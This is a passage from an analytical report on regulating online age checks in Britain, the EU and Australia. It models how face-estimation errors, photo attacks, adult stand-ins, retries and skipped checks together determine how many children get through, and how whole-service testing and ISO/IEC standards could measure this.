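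The services' own records don't separate these causes either. Services later identified fewer than 0.04% of the users who had completed a check as under 18, through reports from other users or automatic detection. Ofcom points out that this low figure could mean the checks work well, or that services rarely find the children who get past them. The survey fits the second explanation better.

In the monitoring study, 47% of the pornography services that children visited had no age check. Ofcom found that checks seem to reduce children's access to the websites that use them properly, but that users move to websites without them.

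Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026), a web summary, states that highly effective age checks work when services implement them properly. The full report is more cautious, describing its findings as early and offering no definitive conclusion on effectiveness. It is the better guide, particularly because the summary's phrases "highly effective" and "implement them properly" come close to assuming that the checks work.

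Ofcom also tried a more promising test of results, using the four social media services that infer age from behaviour. It compared the number of users each service treated as children with its own estimate of how many children used the service. Some services' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's. Ofcom counted people who browse without logging in, and the services generally didn't, which may explain part of the gap. But Ofcom concluded that some services may have missed a significant proportion of their child users.

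A similar comparison could help with face checks, because it counts children who are missing for any reason. If a ten-year-old's mother took the check for him, the service would record him as an adult. An accuracy test would not detect this, but he would still be missing from the service's total number of children. The comparison can't identify him or distinguish a stand-in from an estimation error, but it could show a regulator that a service with excellent test results has far too few children in its records.

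### From 18 to 16

Britain plans to ban under-16s from ten of the largest social media platforms from March 2027, and the government asked Ofcom which checks would work at that age. Ofcom published its answer on 29 October in *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK social media ban* that Ofcom accepts four methods: facial age estimation, bank records, digital identity services and matching a face to photo ID. Ofcom dropped credit card, mobile network and email-based checks because they can only show that someone is 18.

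Face estimates can be wrong by a few years, so Ofcom suggests backing them up with a second method. VPNLab's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026) calls this a challenge age and says the second check is usually an ID document. It reports that 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 have neither a passport nor a driving licence. Stanciuc reports that about 90% of people that age have a bank account, which could help some of those without either document, although all four methods depend on photo ID at some stage.

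Ofcom used the same four criteria for age checks at 16 as at 18. It accepts that no check can stop everyone from getting round it, and plans to publish, within a year of the ban's start, research on how children do so. It has not yet issued its guidance for platforms, and the government intends to decide which checks to require by the end of 2026.

The government also wants to spare many adults a new check. According to its *Fact sheet new rules to protect children online*, they won't need one if their account has been open for more than 16 years, has a credit card connected to it or uses an email address with a verified age. An account that old is excellent evidence that the person who opened it is over 16, but it doesn't show who uses the account today. A 13-year-old who has taken over her father's old account would pass without a facial check.

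### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect them. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors describe the measures it expects. Like Ofcom's guidance, they advise platforms on how to meet a legal duty, and the Commission refers to them when judging whether a platform has complied.

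The Commission's guidelines call for age verification rather than estimation for pornography and gambling, while Ofcom accepts a facial age estimate for pornography if there are suitable safeguards. The Commission also accepts estimation for lower-risk services. It judges methods by their accuracy, reliability, robustness, non-intrusiveness and non-discrimination. Ofcom has similar criteria for all of these except non-intrusiveness, for which it refers services to data protection law.

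The guidelines go beyond accuracy, since robustness includes how easily a minor can get round the check. However, they set no error limit and no separate test of whether the person who passed is the person who later uses the service. The EU's own app addresses this more directly by requiring the user to unlock it each time.

### Australia's under-16 rule

Australia's rule, in force since 10 December 2025, requires certain social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million. Platforms can choose their methods, but they can't make government ID the only way to prove an age. A platform can take reasonable steps and still miss some children, so one child passing an age check with a picture, as in the disputed Snapchat story, wouldn't prove a breach.

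VPNLab reports that the British government presents "highly effective" as a tougher standard than "reasonable steps". It is tougher in principle, because it concerns how well the check works, not just the effort behind it. But without a numerical limit, the difference depends on what each regulator accepts. On Ofcom's behalf, Griffiths (2026) argued in *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott* that clear law makes compliance and enforcement easier, and asked the government to make its regulations as specific as possible.

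The report on the Australian government's technology trial came out in 2025, before the rule took effect. It describes a two-year buffer as typical, which means a pass mark of 18 when the age limit is 16. As calculated earlier, most 16-year-olds would fail at that mark despite being old enough, so a platform that used it would need a second check for them.

The trial's findings on age estimation and liveness detection can't show whether the person at the camera will be the one using the account. The law gives platforms less reason to find out, because its wording covers who has an account rather than who uses it. If a father passes the age check and gives his 14-year-old daughter the password, she can watch videos on his account without having one of her own, and the platform may still have done everything the law requires.

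## How do the errors combine in one service?

The test results for an age check usually include two error rates: how often the estimator passes underage faces, and how often liveness detection accepts a picture. Suppose these are 2% and 5%. Their product, one in a thousand, would be the share of children who get through only if every child had to beat both checks. A girl who shows her own face has to beat only the age estimator, because she is alive and present. A boy who holds up a picture of his mother will have little trouble with the age estimate, so he only has to get the picture past liveness detection. A live adult will normally pass both checks.

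### Adding up the three routes

The share of children who get through depends on what they present to the camera:

share who get through = h·f + p·s + v·t

Here h, p and v are the shares of children who present their own face, a picture or a live adult, and they add up to 100%. Their pass rates are f, s and t, in the same order. A pass means getting through the whole check, so a picture counts towards s only if liveness detection accepts it and the estimator puts it above the pass mark.

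The figures in this example are invented:

| What the child presents | Share of children | Pass rate | Children who get through this way, as a share of all children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own face | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Picture | 8% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Live adult | 2% | 95% | 1.9% |
| Total | 100% | | 4.1% |

One child in fifty has an adult's help, but these children make up almost half of those who get through. Perfect picture detection would lower the total only to 3.7%. Halving f would lower it to 3.2%, as would halving the number of stand-ins if the children left without one showed their own faces instead.

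Of the six inputs, f is the best known because NIST's benchmark measures it. Biometric Update reported that the lowest rate in that benchmark was 0.017. Laboratory tests give a rough idea of s, but the test of working adult websites doesn't, because it counted the providers that failed rather than the share of pictures they accepted. The value of t should be close to 100%, because the software wrongly rejects only a few adults.

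The shares p and v are much less certain, because surveys mix stand-ins with other kinds of help. If p stays at 8% and v is between 0 and 5%, the total is between 2.2% and 6.9%. That range is far wider than the gain from halving f, so a service can't work out how many children get through from its software's error rates alone, even if it knows them exactly.

### When liveness detection matters most

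Liveness detection makes the most difference when many children show pictures. In the next table, the shares vary and are again invented, while f stays at 2% and t at 95%. Without liveness detection, s is also 95%, assuming a picture passes as often as a live adult.

| Own face, picture, live adult | No liveness detection | Accepts 5% of pictures | Accepts no pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
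| 90%, 8%, 2% | 11.3% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 68%, 30%, 2% | 31.8% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| 80%, 8%, 12% | 20.6% | 13.4% | 13.0% |

In the second row, adding an ordinary detector cuts the total by 7.2 percentage points, and making the detector perfect cuts it by only another 0.4. This supports Ofcom's decision in the AVS case that a photo upload without liveness detection cannot be highly effective. It also suggests that a service with a decent detector should improve something else next, unless very many of its users present pictures.

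The estimator is usually the bigger problem at lower age limits. In the earlier example with a limit of 16 and a pass mark of 18, 10% of 15-year-olds passed with their own faces. With f at 10% and the original shares, 11.3% of children get through, and perfect picture detection would lower that only to 10.9%.

The formula treats the shares as fixed, but children will change their behaviour in response to the check. If a service has no liveness detection and children find out, it could move from the second row of the table to the third. Better detection could also lead some children to ask an adult instead. Suppose picture detection becomes perfect in the original example. If one in thirty of the children who would have shown a picture finds an adult, and the rest show their own faces, the total is back at 4.1%. So a service can't work out the benefit of a better detector from its error rate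 alone.

### Repeated tries

So far each child has had one try. If the chance of passing is 2% each time and the tries are independent, the chance of passing at least once in five tries is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

Errors on repeated tries with the same face are not independent, though. NIST ran its first six algorithms on frames from a phone video of a 58-year-old staff member. The estimates varied by a few years from frame to frame but stayed on the same side of the true age. This is only one person, but the overestimates in Noah Kalina's self-portraits are consistent with it. Part of the error is specific to the face and recurs on every try, and the rest is noise that varies between tries. Hanaoka and colleagues report that NIST has since added results on this noise to its benchmark website.

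The table shows how much this matters. In all three cases, an average of 2% of children pass on the first try.

| Tries allowed | All tries independent | One child in ten has a 20% chance each time, the rest have none | Each child always gets the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 8.9% | 2.0% |

The true figure for five tries is probably between 2% and 9.6%. The middle column is a guess at how errors might cluster.

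Retries also raise the other pass rates. If f is the middle column's 6.7%, tries with pictures are independent, and practically every live adult passes within five tries, s rises from 5% to 23% and the total in the original example rises from 4.1% to 9.9%. A generous retry policy can therefore raise the total by more than halving the estimator's error rate would lower it.

### Retry limits and adults refused by mistake

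eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from Australia's online safety regulator, found that some platforms allowed ten or more attempts at the same check. It puts recommended good practice at no more than five, and accepts that users need another try after a genuine technical mishap.

A cap of five attempts seems reasonable for technical failures, such as a blurred picture or a live person whom liveness detection rejects. If the software wrongly rejects 4% of genuine attempts at random, a single retry cuts the share of genuine users who are rejected to 0.16%. Retrying helps much less for an adult with a poor camera in a dark room, because the cause of the failure is still there. The service should offer that adult a different method without requiring five failures first.

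The case for a retry is weaker when the picture was clear and the estimated age was below the pass mark. In the worked example with a challenge age of 25, a 20-year-old has a 9% chance of passing, and five independent tries would raise it to 38%. But five tries would also raise a 17-year-old's chance from 1.7% to 8%. Letting people try again until they get a high estimate has much the same effect as lowering the challenge age, except that it favours the most persistent users. A service could avoid this by averaging the estimates from all of a user's tries, or by going straight to another kind of check.

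eSafety expects the second option when a platform has reason to doubt a result. Its update gives the example of Jo, a 15-year-old who passes a facial age estimate. Jo's father reports the account, the platform asks for another check, and Jo chooses a facial estimate again and passes again. Correlated errors explain why repeating the method is such a weak response. In the middle column of the table, a child who has passed once has a 20% chance of passing the next time, ten times the average, and a 67% chance if the platform allows five tries. A bank or document check makes different mistakes, so it can catch what the face estimate missed.

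Stricter limits will turn away more people who are old enough. eSafety received some complaints about this but did not think the problem was widespread on any platform. This is only mildly reassuring, because many users had not yet had to take a check.

### Testing the whole chain

Testing the complete service can reveal failures that no component score includes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check*, reports that testers opened 50 accounts on nine of the ten platforms covered by the law, giving the user's age as 16, and none of the platforms asked for proof. The test involved KJR, the firm that ran the Australian government's technology trial. The testers concluded that the problem comes before the photo check, at the stage that is supposed to flag likely minors.

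This shows that a new user could sign up without a check, but it does not show how many children keep their accounts. eSafety found that some platforms' models for inferring age from behaviour took months to flag a child with confidence. In eSafety's survey of 898 parents in early 2026, 67% of those whose child still had an account said the platform had not yet asked for the child's age to be verified.

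Skipped checks can matter more than anything in the formula. If a share u of children never meet a check, the share who get in is

u + (1 − u)(h·f + p·s + v·t)

With u at 50% and the original figures, 52.1% of children get in. Halving the estimator's false positive rate changes that to 51.6%.

A fuller test would start at sign-up, use participants whose ages the testers have confirmed from documents, and continue after the age check:

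| Part of the test | What the testers record |
|---|---|
| Sign-up and first use | Whether the service asks for a check, and when |
| Own faces | The pass rate for each year of age |
| Pictures, injected images and live stand-ins | A separate pass rate for each class |
| People who are old enough | How many fail liveness detection, how many get too low an estimate, and how many still can't get in after trying the alternatives |
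| Retries | The result after each try, up to the service's limit |
| Later use | Whether someone else can use the account, and whether the service notices |

The test should use the same settings as the live service. Testers would need around 750 children of the relevant age to measure a pass rate of about 2% to within one percentage point.

Even this test would give only the pass rates. Testers decide who shows a picture and who brings an adult, so the test can't measure how often children do either. Those figures have to come from surveys or studies of real accounts, and the result should be reported as a range.

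Current practice falls short of this. Guest, Lievens and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Age Estimation*, write that testing of age estimation lags behind testing of biometric identity checks. They distinguish the model's performance from that of the complete system in real use, but all the metrics they list compare estimated ages with true ages, so none would show whether someone else had taken the check in the user's place. In Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation raises technical, legal, interdisciplinary questions*, Guest says that work on detecting attacks is "very much in its infancy" because researchers are still trying to get performance assessment right. He wants evaluations to include attempts to get round the check, and calls for independent assessment of suppliers' claims.

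### What the ISO/IEC 27566 series covers

The international standard for age assurance can accommodate most of these tests. Part 1, which ISO/IEC published in December 2025 and offers for free, has clauses on binding, indicators of effectiveness, testability, resistance to attack and the reuse of results. It leaves policy makers to specify which indicators they want, so a regulator concerned about stand-ins would have to ask for evidence about them.

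Classification accuracy, which the ISO/IEC standard defines as the percentage of age results that are correct, can be misleading. If a test has 900 adults and 100 children and the gate lets everybody in, its classification accuracy is 90%, although it stops no one. An adult standing in for a child may not count as an error either, because "over 18" is the correct result for the adult at the camera. This is a binding failure, which the standard defines separately.

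Under the standard's definition, a presentation attack can be a single attempt or a transaction with several attempts, so testers have to state which they counted. With the figures above, a tester who counts single attempts with a picture would report a pass rate of 5%, and one who counts sessions of five attempts would report 23%.

Part 3 comes closest to a whole-chain test. Biometric Update's *Age assurance standard builds out with new draft* reports that it reached the Draft International Standard stage and went out for a 12-week ballot. The draft covers indicators such as accuracy, binding and privacy, along with test methods, sampling and reporting. The abstract of ISO/IEC's *Age assurance systems Part 3* says that it applies to "age-assurance systems or components", so a supplier may be able to use it for only one component, and a buyer should check what the supplier tested.

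Part 2, also still a draft, gives guidance on choosing between technical approaches. It adds no requirements to those in Part 1, according to ISO27001security, a website about security standards.

An early draft of the testing part shows how hard it is to reduce a system to one score. ISO/IEC's *Information technology, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2023) called for a headline figure that averages the share of eligible people accepted and the share of ineligible people refused. The open gate, which accepts everyone, would score 50%. The draft set minimums of 90% for "basic" age assurance, 99% for "standard", 99.9% for "enhanced" and 99.99% for "strict".

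With a challenge age of 25, Regula's algorithm in NIST's August 2025 results would score about 93%, because it refuses more than 99% of 14- to 17-year-olds but also sends about one adult in eight to a second check. That score would count as "basic", even though the algorithm is good at keeping children out. The draft let suppliers explain such a buffer beside the headline score, and it had a separate assessment for presentation attacks. A system failed that assessment if one attack within the agreed level of difficulty succeeded. This rule is stricter than an average and sensible for a security certificate, but it doesn't produce a value for s.

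### Limits on testing with children

Testers can't measure f without children's faces, and Guest and colleagues describe access to such images as highly restricted. In Biometric Update's *NIST finds biometric age estimation effective in first benchmark*, Patrick Grother cites ethical and privacy problems as well as cost. He also warns that artificial faces may look real to people but still cause the software to produce very different results.

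But much of the whole-chain test doesn't need children. Adult testers can present pictures, act as stand-ins and hand an account to a colleague, using test accounts that the service classifies as belonging to minors. Children are needed mainly to show their own faces, with a parent's consent, their own agreement and the right to stop at any time. The page behind the age check should be a harmless substitute, so that a child who passes doesn't see pornography or enter a chat with strangers.

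Nobody should coach children to deceive a check, even to make a test more realistic. Adults can only imitate how a child uses an account, so the test will provide the least evidence about whether a service detects a child after an adult has passed the check for them.
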